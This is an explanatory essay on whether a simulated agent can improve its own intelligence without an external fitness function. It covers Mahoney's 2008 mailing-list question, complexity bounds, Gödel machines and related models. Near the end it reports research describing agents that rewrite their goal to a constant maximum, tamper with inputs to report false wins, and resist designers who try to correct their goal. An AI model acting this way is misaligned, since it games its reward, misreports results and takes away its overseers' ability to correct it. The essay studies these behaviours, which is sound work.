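# Can a Simulated Agent Improve Its Own Intelligence Without an External Fitness Function?

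## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself and thereby gets better at making further improvements. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of current systems, connects the idea with the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested that humans might never need to invent anything again once one sufficiently capable machine existed.

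Writers now use the term for different things. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some people apply it to any feedback in which a model's abilities help to improve models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for growth without human help. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, includes even cases where humans still do almost all of the work. These disagreements are about how strong the feedback must be and how much of the work people can still do. An older question, from 2008, is who judges whether a change was an improvement.

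### Mahoney's question

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, posted on 15 June, Matt Mahoney (2008) asked SL4, a mailing list about the prospect of machines smarter than people, whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement (RSI). He meant a simulated environment whose agents raise their own intelligence, or some other suitable quantity. The agents could start far below human level and improve until they reached the computational limits of the simulation. He suggested that they might edit their own code in a simplified language that the designer chooses.

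He ruled out two easy answers. In one, agents alter themselves or their copies at random, and a fitness function they did not choose determines which ones survive. The other was any simulation that gives the agents outside information on how to improve.

Mahoney listed arguments for and against the possibility of self-improvement. In its favour, he noted that people already improve themselves through school and practice, though he doubted that this counts. He also noted that Moore's law would give computers the power of a human brain within a few decades, after which making a machine more intelligent should take only a simple hardware upgrade. He further argued that evolution had built brains that can learn about 10^9 bits of knowledge from only about 10^7 bits of genetic information, so human minds should be able to understand their own code. Against it, he cited the claim that a program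 cannot output another of greater Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. He added that nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200. He knew of no model of self-improvement outside evolution, and if no simple model existed, he saw little reason to think humans were close to achieving it in reality. He also objected that an agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent, which is what makes the question hard.

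Five days later another subscriber, Stuart Armstrong, called his own proposed model crude and complained that "figuring out for themselves" had no clear definition. Mahoney replied that he meant "the parent has sole authority to make fitness decisions for its children". He admitted that this might be unachievable, since events beyond the parent's control can kill a child. He also rejected models in which the designer cripples an agent and lets it recover, unless the crippled agent can tell whether its offspring has lost the handicap. Even then, the agents could only regain the level of the uncrippled original.

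By September, Mahoney had tightened the other exclusion. In a message that Denis (2008), a fellow subscriber, quoted in reply, he proposed that recursive self-improvement uses no external information beyond what was available at the start. A program that receives no outside data after it starts is a closed system. He added that the agents must know the goal, know how to compute it, and be able to test themselves or their offspring for progress. He excluded evolution, human education and economic development because the goal of each system differs from the goals of the individuals in it. He would count books on how to write books, and computer-aided design of faster computers, as recursive self-improvement.

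Those last examples fit badly with his own rule, since engineers who design computers take in outside data every day. Treating sole authority and closure as separate conditions is cleaner. An agent that reads the internet but judges its own offspring could meet the first condition but not the second, while a genetic algorithm on a sealed machine meets only the second.

### Agents, fitness functions and self-modification

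*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an interactive computational system that perceives its environment, makes decisions and performs tasks. The definition is meant for systems built on language models. In a toy world, an agent can be much simpler, perhaps a few dozen instructions that read and write some memory.

A genetic algorithm is a search method that imitates breeding. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies them with random changes, often mixes parts of two parents, and lets the better candidates supply more of the next generation. A fitness function determines which candidates are better. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a metric that describes which phenotypes (the bodies or behaviours that genomes produce) the process favours, reflecting the researcher's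 goal, and compares the researcher to a horse breeder who mates the fastest animals. For a legged robot, the metric might be the distance the robot walks before it falls. Mahoney wanted to do without an external fitness function, which is one that the designer supplies and that determines from outside which agents survive.

Self-modification is a program changing its own code or parameters, for better or worse. A program can easily do this by overwriting one of its instructions at random, though this will quite likely break it. Denis called rewriting one's own code an illusion, because a computer can treat the same memory cells as program or as data, and Mahoney conceded the point about code and data. A demonstration therefore has to show how the edited part affects later behaviour, especially later edits, and not only that a program edited a file containing its source.

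### Who proposes, who accepts, who measures

Any process of improvement involves three jobs: proposing a change, accepting or discarding it, and measuring whether the result is better. People often don't distinguish these jobs when they talk about "self-improvement". Liu and colleagues call the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes the "improver", a useful term for the part of an agent that does this work on the agent itself. The acceptance rule is whatever determines whether to keep a change, wherever that decision is made.

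Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, show why acceptance and measurement need separate names. They divide a self-improving agent into a solver that performs tasks, a proposer that suggests updates, and a gate that accepts or rejects them. Each solver θ has a true score J(θ), its expected result over the whole distribution of tasks. An update in round t changes the true score by

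Δ_t = J(candidate) − J(current solver).

The gate can't measure J directly. It compares scores on a finite sample of tasks, so chance can make the worse program score higher. Suppose the current solver truly gets 70% of tasks right and the candidate 68%. On 50 sampled tasks, the current solver may well get 35 right and the candidate 36, and a "greedy" gate, which accepts any higher observed score, will install the worse program. Reusing the same sample increases the risk of such errors, because later candidates can come to fit the peculiarities of that sample.

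Gao and colleagues tested this with language-model agents on question answering and programming. On average, 45.59% of the updates the greedy gate accepted were inferior. Their own gate, which requires statistical evidence before accepting an update, reduced this to 2.78%. A long record of accepted changes is therefore weak evidence of improvement, even when the acceptance rule explicitly tests the right skill.

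So the experimenter has to measure intelligence, but this need not breach Mahoney's terms. Whether a number is a fitness function depends on how it is used. An experimenter can give every agent an intelligence test every thousand steps and write the scores to a file that no agent can read. If the scores never reach the agents and never affect which of them survive, the test is an observer's measure. To check this, the experimenter can delete the testing code, rerun the world from the same random seed, and see whether its history is identical, bit for bit.

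That check can miss selection by the experimenter. An experimenter who reads the marks, stops the dull runs and restarts from the promising ones is selecting among whole worlds instead of agents. Tuning the mutation rate until the marks rise is a weaker form of selection.

Genesis, a recent artificial-life platform, shows that a score can still influence which agents live after the designer removes the fitness score. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026) phased out a fitness score over 2,000 generations, leaving agents that move about and secrete chemicals on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. Seven of twelve runs sustained evolutionary activity afterwards. Sharma tracked the agents with several statistics, including how far a standard compression algorithm can shrink a record of their behaviour. These statistics are observer's measures. But Genesis also contains an archive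 that scores the novelty of behaviour, prunes lineages that crowd out the rest, and reintroduces stored genotypes when novelty falls too low. More than 90% of runs failed without the archive, compared with 41.7% with it.

### Four places for the acceptance rule

In the familiar case, such as a walking robot, a score chosen by the designer determines what counts as an improvement. The agent has no part in that decision and need not represent what the designer wants.

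The rule can also be part of the simulated world, as in survival selection, where nobody computes a score. Programs compete for limited resources such as processor time or storage space, and those that last long enough to reproduce become more common. Lehman and colleagues describe this as the digital version of natural selection. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) quotes Thomas Ray, who built a world of self-copying programs called Tierra, on the drawback of setting the selection mechanism in advance: organisms "are not free to invent their own fitness functions".

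A designer can still build a score into the laws of the simulated world. In Avida, a descendant of Tierra, programs copy themselves, but they copy faster if they solve computational problems that the user has specified. In one well-known experiment, the designers rewarded nine such problems of increasing complexity. Even without such rewards, survival falls short of Mahoney's gloss, because the parent does not decide which child lives. Experiments in such a world can at most answer the weaker question of whether intelligence can rise when nobody tests for it.

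Competition with an opponent can determine which changes are accepted. Taylor describes how Karl Sims evolved pairs of simulated creatures that fought for possession of a cube, so each creature's success depended on its rival. Mahoney considered a parent and child who play chess to the death. In such contests, the standard rises as the rivals improve, without a new test from the designer, although the designer still writes the rules. However, winning does not reliably indicate greater ability. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, identify "intransitive superiority" as a central difficulty, in which A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

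Finally, the agent itself can hold the rule, as Mahoney asked. Schmidhuber's *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* describes a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful, without outside approval. But the designer defines "useful" through a utility function written into the program's axioms at the start, which exposes an ambiguity in Mahoney's condition. If a designer copied the walking-distance score into every robot and let each robot grade its own offspring, the robots would make the decisions themselves but use a standard that came from outside.

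In June he objected to a fitness function "not of the agent's choosing", which seems to exclude this. His September wording seems to allow it, since he asked only that agents know the goal and can test for progress. The September wording is more workable because every program starts with something its designer wrote. Using it means asking, for any claimed example, both where the rule runs and who wrote its standard.

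Real systems often mix these arrangements, and many add a validity check, a mechanical test that a changed program still runs and keeps its interfaces. Zhou and colleagues list validity checks among the acceptance criteria in current use, alongside results on single tasks, benchmark scores and combined metrics. Some systems keep every change without a separate check. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats independence as a matter of degree. It uses the term "loop closure" for how far a system generates its own tasks, obtains its own feedback, and selects and commits its own updates without intervention.

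### Changing, improving, and improving the improver

A simple hill-climbing program can illustrate the remaining distinction. The program starts at position 0 on a number line and has a peak at 100. Its height at position x is −|x − 100|, so positions closer to 100 are higher. It tries a step, compares heights, and moves only if the new position is higher. It would normally pick directions at random, but here it tries right, left, right, left to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

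With a fixed step of 1, the program gains one unit on every odd-numbered try and nothing on the even ones. It reaches the peak on try 199, having improved a hundred times without getting any better at improving.

The program can also adjust its own step, doubling it after a success and multiplying it by 2^(−1/4), or about 0.84, after a failure. Four failures cancel one success, so the step holds steady when one try in five succeeds.

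| Try | Position with fixed step | Adjustable step on this try | Position with adjustable step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 8.0 | 18.3 |
| 13 | 7 | 22.6 | 54.3 |
| 15 | 8 | 38.1 | 92.4 |
| 27 | 14 | 11.3 | 103.7 |

This is a version of the one-fifth success rule, which three groups discovered independently between 1968 and 1973, according to *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018). Very small steps succeed often but gain little, and very large ones mostly overshoot. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) explains the target of one fifth as a compromise between the success rates that work best on two standard test landscapes.

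Any move is a change to the program's state. If the program accepted every try at a fixed step of 1, it would move back and forth between 0 and 1 forever and make no overall progress. An improvement is a move to higher ground. The step size is part of the improver because it determines which positions the program proposes next, and a better step size makes later improvements come faster. Over the first 15 tries, the program with an adjustable step size gains about 6.2 units per try, compared with roughly 0.5 for the program with a fixed one.

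The improver can also get worse. After try 15, the adjustable program is 7.6 units from the peak with a step of 76, and its next eleven tries all fail while the step shrinks. That step would have been excellent at position 0, but it is useless at 92. Two improvers can therefore be ranked only if they start from the same place and get the same number of tries. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) uses a matching distinction from Duan and colleagues. Recursion is "structural" when an inherited revision controls a later round of improvement, and "effective" when it yields better successors under comparable budgets and independent assessment.

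A purely structural test is easy to pass. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) asks whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. The adjustable hill-climber passes, though few people would call it a step towards an intelligence explosion. Its recursion goes exactly one level deep, since the program never edits the numbers 2 and 0.84. *Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022) treats such factors as algorithm settings that users are not meant to tune for each problem. The hill-climber also fails Mahoney's test, because the height it climbs is a score that the designer wrote.

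The same levels appear in larger systems. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a coding agent that improves itself by noticing that it keeps submitting untested patches and revising its own instructions. In the recursive variant, the agent revises the procedure it uses to make such revisions, and trial rounds of improvement test whether the new procedure produces better agents on the same total budget.

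A rule that keeps only changes that raise the task score can easily discard changes that would help an agent improve itself later. Zhou and colleagues imagine an agent whose web searches keep failing for reasons its logs do not record. The agent first edits its logging code, which does not fix the searches. From the fuller logs, it learns that the search tool rejects its date format, and it fixes the dates in the next round. The rule would have discarded the logging edit, and with it the evidence needed for the repair. The hill-climber avoids this problem only because its designer exempted the step size from the acceptance rule. Doubling the step does not raise the program's height, so the rule would otherwise reject it.

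## Mathematical arguments about programs that rewrite themselves

### How much information a closed program can gain

A program can output another program of greater Kolmogorov complexity, contrary to the wording of one of Mahoney's arguments against self-improvement. In the thread that followed Mahoney's question, Peter de Blanc described a machine that outputs a copy of itself with a model number one higher. Every machine in this line has a different model number, so the line contains infinitely many different machines. But fewer than 2^(K+1) programs have a length of K bits or less, so only finitely many machines can have a complexity of K or less. Some descendant must therefore be more complex than the first machine, whatever the first machine's complexity.

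A weaker claim does hold, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Start a deterministic program P₁ in a closed system. It outputs a successor P₂, P₂ outputs P₃, and so on. To describe Pₙ, one could write out its code in full. One could also write down P₁, the number n, and an instruction to keep running each program's output until the n-th program appears. The shortest description of Pₙ cannot be longer than this one, so:

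K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + small terms.

Suppose n, the number of rewrites, is one million. Writing n in binary takes 20 digits, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. Marking where the number ends takes about ten more bits, and the instruction to keep running the outputs adds a constant that does not depend on n. Apart from that constant, a million rewrites add at most about 30 bits to the description, about as much as four letters of plain text.

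Mahoney proved a bound of this kind in a September 2008 draft paper. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy states the bound as O(log n), meaning growth no faster than a constant multiple of log n, and concludes that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

The derivation requires a deterministic, closed system, because each truly random bit or bit of outside data that enters can add a bit of complexity. Most simulations generate their "random" numbers from a short seed, which counts as part of P₁. The bound then covers whole populations, since picking out one agent among a million takes only about 20 more bits. So small a limit on complexity gains does not rule out a rise in intelligence. Genetic algorithms that run from a fixed seed on a sealed computer are subject to the same limit, and they can still turn simulated robots that fall over into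 robots that walk.

### Why complexity is a poor measure of ability

The argument fails because a program's complexity does not measure its ability. A file of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits but cannot do anything. De Blanc's machines grow more complex merely by counting. Conversely, a program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end would fit on a few pages, although no computer could finish running it.

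Running time is the main thing Kolmogorov complexity leaves out. For example, each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it. A program can compute the 40th by calling itself to get the 39th and the 38th, then computing each of those the same way, which takes 331,160,281 calls in total. A program that starts from the bottom and remembers the last two numbers needs about 40 additions. Both programs are a few lines long and compute the same thing. An agent that replaced the slow program with the fast one would gain almost no information, but if it were limited to a million steps, it could compute the 40th number only after the change. Every simulated agent has some limit like this, so speed is a large part of its ability.

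The bound does limit some things. A closed program cannot determine how a coin landed outside the system, however it rewrites itself. A program that correctly decides, for every program up to N bits long, whether it ever halts must itself have a complexity of about N bits. A closed line of programs can therefore do this only up to a length close to the complexity of its first member. But this limit is extremely high. Many famous conjectures are equivalent to the claim that some short program, which searches for a counterexample, never halts. A program that could settle all such cases up to even a few thousand bits would be far better at mathematics than anything that now exists.

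Gains in speed can also run out long before any ceiling on information matters. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) considers a program that optimises other programs for speed and then processes its own code. He suggests that the first pass might make it 20% faster, the second 3%, and that after a few more passes the gain would reach zero. The figures are illustrative. Each pass makes the optimiser run faster, but it still looks for the same inefficiencies, so it would have to get better at finding them to keep gaining speed.

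### Testing a successor that is smarter than its parent

Mahoney's other objection was that an agent able to produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy turns the claim about producing one into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve problem X. If it rewrites itself and the new version solves X, then the rewriting was part of how the original program solved X, so the original could solve it after all.

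The claim that a program cannot write a successor more capable than itself is correct if time is unlimited, since whatever the successor does counts as something the original program eventually caused. The claim does not hold when there is a deadline. A slow Fibonacci program can fail to finish within a million steps yet write a successor that does finish. The rewriting also takes time, but the agent only has to do it once and can use the faster routine from then on.

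Five days after raising his objection about testing, Mahoney suggested getting around it by using problems that are hard to solve and easy to check. His examples included factoring the product of two random 1,000-digit primes, finding a subset of a list of integers that adds up to zero, proving theorems, and finding a shorter program that outputs a given snapshot of Wikipedia.

Factoring shows the difference between finding an answer and checking it. To factor 8,051 by trying primes in order, a program divides by 2, 3, 5 and so on until it reaches the 23rd prime, 83, which divides it exactly, giving 97. To check the answer, the program multiplies 83 by 97 once. Multiplying two 1,000-digit primes by the school method takes about a million single-digit multiplications, but factoring their product by trial division would take far longer than the age of the universe. Better factoring methods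 exist, but nobody has published one for ordinary computers that comes close to the speed of multiplication.

A parent can therefore test a child that is far better at factoring. It picks two large random primes, which takes little compute, multiplies them, and gives the child the product. The parent already knows the factors, so it never needs to factor anything. If factoring is hard, this is also a counterexample to Mahoney's further claim that choosing a set of hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

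Mahoney objected that people call a problem hard only because many have tried and failed to solve it. He also claimed, wrongly, that "There are no provably hard problems". Chess generalised to a board of n by n squares is provably hard: any program that can determine the winner from every position needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. But generalised chess does not suit his purpose, because nobody knows a fast way to check the answers. A proof that White can force a win would normally have to give White's reply to every possible defence, and that list can grow exponentially too.

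Mahoney's scheme needs a problem that is hard to solve but quick to check, and whether any such problem exists is the P versus NP question. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution within such a bound. For problems whose solutions are quick to check, the claim that only an equally capable agent can test a more capable one amounts roughly to P = NP. Mahoney strongly suspected that the two classes differ, but noted in 2008 that nobody had proved it.

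He also pointed out that a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough, because a problem that is hard in general can have easy cases. Finding a subset that adds up to zero is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. But the set {1, 2, …, n} obviously has no such subset, and adding −1 to it creates one. An examiner needs problems that are hard in typical cases and a fast way to generate them. Factoring random products of primes seems to meet this requirement, but P ≠ NP would not by itself prove that it does.

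For a toy experiment, these gaps matter less than Mahoney thought. The problems need to be hard only for the current agents, which have a budget of a million steps, rather than for every possible program. The world can switch to longer numbers whenever the agents master the current length. If an agent found a fast way to factor numbers of any length, the test would no longer distinguish between agents, but that would be a major discovery in computer science. The missing proof does matter for a claim that improvement could go on forever.

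A more serious limitation is that a factoring test measures only factoring. A child that passes is better at factoring but might be worse at everything else, including writing its own successor. Yampolskiy asks how to rank two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker. He also cites Rice's theorem, by which no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as being very intelligent. A parent can still test its child on a sample of tasks, but it has to choose those tasks.

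In a message to another mailing list, Mahoney considered a broad measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed, an agent's expected reward across environments that random programs generate. In practice a tester can only sample these environments, and Mahoney complained that nobody knows which ones are useful. He wrote that anyone who did know would already be that intelligent, or would "at least have an iterative process to get there". The second possibility is a large concession, because he had asked for such a process.

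### Mahoney's definition of a self-improving program

The September draft also formally defined what it means for a program to have a goal, and Yampolskiy restates the definition. A goal is a function G that assigns a real number, or score, to every natural number. P(t) is the number that program P outputs when given t as input and t steps to run, or 0 if it has not finished by then. P has goal G at time t if at least one longer time limit gives a higher score than t does, and none gives a lower one.

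A program Q improves on P if both have goal G and Q scores higher at some time limit, subject to a further condition about later limits. An improving sequence is an endless series of programs, each improving on the one before. Mahoney allows a special input, −1, on which a program outputs another program. A program P₁ is recursively self-improving if it begins an improving sequence in which each program outputs the next on input −1.

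Mahoney announced that he had written such a program and called it "rather trivial". A trivial example is easy to construct with the identity goal, under which a program's score is the number it outputs. *Artificial Superintelligence*, a preprint by Reddy (2020) that repeats the definition, uses this goal. Let P₁ print t, let P₂ print 2t, and let Pᵢ print i times t. On input −1, each program prints its own code with i raised by one. Once the time limit is long enough for a multiplication, every program scores higher than the one before, so the series should qualify, although nobody would call the later programs more intelligent. This construction is de Blanc's machine with its model number turned into a score. The n-th program contains about log₂ n more bits than the first, as the complexity bound allows.

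Reddy's other example is a program whose goal is to find large prime numbers within t steps. It varies its own source code and tests whether the variants find larger primes. This example is more interesting because the agent does its own testing and improvement takes some work. But a person chose the goal, as with every G in Mahoney's definition.

Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, challenged the definition on different grounds. He argued that a program that overwrites some of its own instructions gains at most the use of the memory cells that held them. The number of those cells is fixed, so the gain stops mattering as the problem grows. His example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a pile of discs between pegs. A short recursive program solves it by keeping a list of pending moves. An observer who mistook that list for the program would see a program that constantly rewrites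 itself, although its instructions never change.

Beyond the general point about code and data, Mahoney conceded to him that, under the draft's definitions, a program that rewrites itself does not differ from a simple program with a goal whose output would improve if it had more time. This is because a single fixed program can run P₁ on input −1, run the resulting program on −1, and continue this way for half of its allotted time, then use the latest version to produce an answer. The fixed program never edits itself, yet it goes through the same series of improvements.

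This undermines any definition based only on inputs and outputs. Denis eventually measured improvement by time and memory. He imagined a general problem solver that finds the shortest program for a problem, converts it into an efficient one, and runs it. Improving this solver would mean making those steps use less time and memory. He thought it hopeless to make the solver improve itself for all problems, and expected progress to come from restricting it to the kinds of problem that actually occur.

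### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is the best-known attempt to specify a program that improves the part of itself that makes improvements and never accepts a bad change. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referring formulas inspired it.

1. The designer loads it with a program p that has two parts: a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher.
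2. The designer also supplies axioms. They describe what each hardware instruction does, what each action costs, which inputs count as reward, whatever people know about the environment, and the text of p itself. Another axiom gives the utility function u, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
3. The proof searcher tries out short programs that build proofs. They can add an axiom to the current proof or apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, and no instruction allows them to add a line that does not follow. They can also write a candidate replacement program, called *switchprog*.
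4. A checking instruction looks at the last line of the proof. It looks for a "target theorem", which states that running *switchprog* now gives higher utility than leaving p as it is.
5. If the theorem is there, the machine runs *switchprog*, which may overwrite any part of p, including the proof searcher. Otherwise the search continues.

Improvement can be recursive here because the proof searcher is part of the code the machine can rewrite. A faster searcher will find later improvements sooner, and the machine can take that into account when it calculates the utility of the change.

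In step 4, "leaving p as it is" means letting p continue its search, which may turn up something better. Suppose the machine expects a total reward of 50 if it never changes, and 60 if it adopts a certain rewrite now. Suppose also that continuing the search would soon produce a rewrite worth 65, even after the delay. Adopting the first rewrite is then worse than leaving p alone, so with true axioms the machine cannot prove the target theorem for it, and keeps searching. Because a rewrite must be proved better than continuing the search, Schmidhuber calls accepted rewrites globally optimal, relative to the utility function, the axioms, the machine's resources and the initial way of searching for proofs.

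Mathematicians have long known from Kleene's second recursion theorem that a program can obtain its own full source code and compute with it, much as some short programs print their own text. This partly answers Yampolskiy's worry that a system would need all of its memory to model itself and have none left for the result. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use the theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code inside an embedded virtual machine and then modifies it. They prove that this program can make the same rewrites as the Gödel machine. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement, so giving a program access to its own code solves only the easier part of the problem.

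The Gödel machine deals with undecidability by making only the rewrites it can prove useful. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and these may include statements that a particular rewrite would help. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". That is hard to accept for engineering, where people adopt most changes because they worked in tests. The machine can learn from tests too, but only if its axioms let it turn the results into a proof about expected reward.

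Trusting a successor raises subtler difficulties. Yampolskiy cites Löb's theorem, by which a sufficiently strong and consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A machine would need such a proof to justify handing over to a successor with the same axioms on the general ground that the successor will only do what it can prove to be good. He also mentions the procrastination paradox, in which making a change tomorrow is as good as making it today, so a machine can have equally good reason to wait every day and never make the change.

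In practice, the time needed to find proofs is the larger obstacle. Searching through all proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher reduces this time by favouring proofs that a short program can generate. It is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. Zhang and colleagues observe that practical systems, including the language-model agents named after the Gödel machine, have given up the guarantee of proof and use statistical evidence instead.

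The Gödel machine comes closer to Mahoney's September wording than any other model here. The agent has the goal, can compute with it, and tests its own successors before accepting them. But the goal comes from outside the agent. For example, one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1, and someone had to choose that reward.

### Wang's model and its logarithmic running time

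If proof takes too much computation, one can instead assume that the agent has a reliable measure of its ability to improve. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) presents a model that gives a definite answer to how fast the agent would then improve itself.

Wang's model has a finite set of programs, each with a score, where lower is better. The system starts with one program, which generates another. If the new program has a better score, it replaces the current one and generates the next candidate. Wang assumes that each program generates candidates with fixed probabilities, so the process is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state.

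One program is the target, and the score of any other program is the expected number of steps from it to the target. The score therefore measures how good a program is as an improver, not how well it performs some other task. Wang works through an example with four programs, with p₁ as the target.

| Program | Chance of proposing p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Expected steps to p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
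| p₁ | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| p₂ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.33 |
| p₃ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.67 |
| p₄ | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 | 3.06 |

The score for p₂ is 1/0.75 = 1.33 steps on average, because it proposes the target three times in four and the system rejects its other proposals. From p₃ there is one chance in four of reaching the target directly, one in four of moving to p₂, and one in two of staying put. This gives E = 1 + 0.25 × 1.33 + 0.5 × E, or 2.67 steps. A test of immediate results would not show that p₄ is only slightly worse than p₃. The program p₄ never proposes the target, but it often proposes p₂, which is a good improver.

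For the simulation, Wang generated ten random sets of programs at each size, doubling from 2 programs to 2^20. The first program in each set proposed all programs with equal probability. Every other program proposed only from its own random selection of 10 to 100 programs. The expected number of steps from the first program to the target grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, and a straight line explained 98.3% of the variation. All 100 runs on one set of 2^20 programs reached the target. Blind guessing in a set of that size would take about a million steps on average.

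These results depend on scores that Wang computes before the run and gives to the system. The computation starts from the target and works backwards, using a method similar to the one route planners use to find shortest paths. For the largest sets, this requires processing nearly 60 million possible transitions between programs. Wang points out that computing the scores takes longer than searching through all the programs for the target. The procedure also requires the target as an input, so it could never find a program that nobody had already identified.

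The model still helps locate the difficulty. With a perfect measure of the ability to improve, even random programs that propose random successors make very fast progress, so the hard part is finding a score that ranks improvers correctly and takes little computation. Wang leaves open how an agent could get one. One suggestion is to give each program a design task whose result is easy to evaluate. Wang also asks what would happen with a noisy or biased score, which is what any real agent would have.

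The model falls further short of Mahoney's standard than the Gödel machine does. The model's programs are lists of probabilities, with no code to inspect or edit. They only generate proposals, while the modeller picks the target, computes the scores and applies the acceptance rule.

### When the agent can rewrite its goal

An agent that can edit all of its code can also edit the part that stores its goal. Suppose the current program scores 0.6 under the present goal and a proposed revision scores 0.7. Another revision replaces the goal with a constant, so that every outcome scores 1. Which revision the agent chooses depends on whether it scores them with the present goal or the replacement.

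| Candidate | Score by the goal it would have | Score by the present goal |
|---|---|---|
| Current program | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Revision | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Program with a constant goal | 1 | 0.1 (assumed) |

If each candidate utility function is scored by its own output, a function that always returns the maximum gets the top score, although it gives an agent no reason to do anything well. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a chess program that types its moves into a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface also lets the program send a command that resets its utility function to return 1 whatever happens. After sending that command, the program gets maximum utility whether or not it wins at chess.

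"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that how an agent evaluates the future determines whether it will replace its goal with a constant one that gives every outcome the maximum score of 1. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. For such an agent, switching to the constant goal is always an optimal choice. If the agent multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor γ, the constant goal is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is the most any plan could be worth. With γ = 0.9, that comes to 10, while a steady score of 0.7 comes to 7.

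An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its current goal, but predicts its own actions as if its program could never change. It expects rewriting itself to have no effect, so it is indifferent to doing so and may damage itself by accident. This is a realistic design error, because in standard theories of agents, actions affect only the environment.

A "realistic" agent judges possible futures by its present goal and also predicts how a rewrite would change its later behavior. In the chess example, it would foresee that a version with a constant goal would stop trying to win, so it would give that future a low score. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had already established that, under some usual assumptions, agents able to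 modify their utility functions will not choose to do so. Everitt and colleagues say that this earlier result shows only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Their own result covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

The theorem assumes an agent that already makes the best possible choices given its beliefs, so no rewrite can improve those choices. It shows that such an agent can keep its goal, but it does not show how a weak agent could become capable. It also does not rule out the agent tampering with its inputs, for example by altering the chess software to report wins that never happened.

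Keeping the goal also has drawbacks. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to fix a mistake in the original goal. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, because trying uncertain actions usually lowers the utility it expects. That could be a serious loss for an agent meant to discover improvements.

An agent that judges changes by its present goal will therefore reject the constant. But at every later step, its present goal is either the one it started with or one it accepted by the standard of that goal, so whoever wrote the starting goal set the standard for the whole series. Letting the agent pick its own starting goal would not help, because it would need some standard to pick by. In this setting, a parent can have sole authority over its children, as Mahoney's condition requires, but no agent can have standards wholly independent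 of a designer.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, show that an agent can also go wrong while its goal stays the same. Their agent makes any change that it can prove will immediately raise its utility, which it calculates from limited data. They call the conflict between raising this number and remaining able to learn the "utility-learning tension".

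One example is an agent that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and can raise the polynomial's degree. With 20 data points, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels, even ones chosen by coin toss. An agent that keeps raising the degree to improve its fit may therefore classify all 20 points correctly but be unable to classify new ones.

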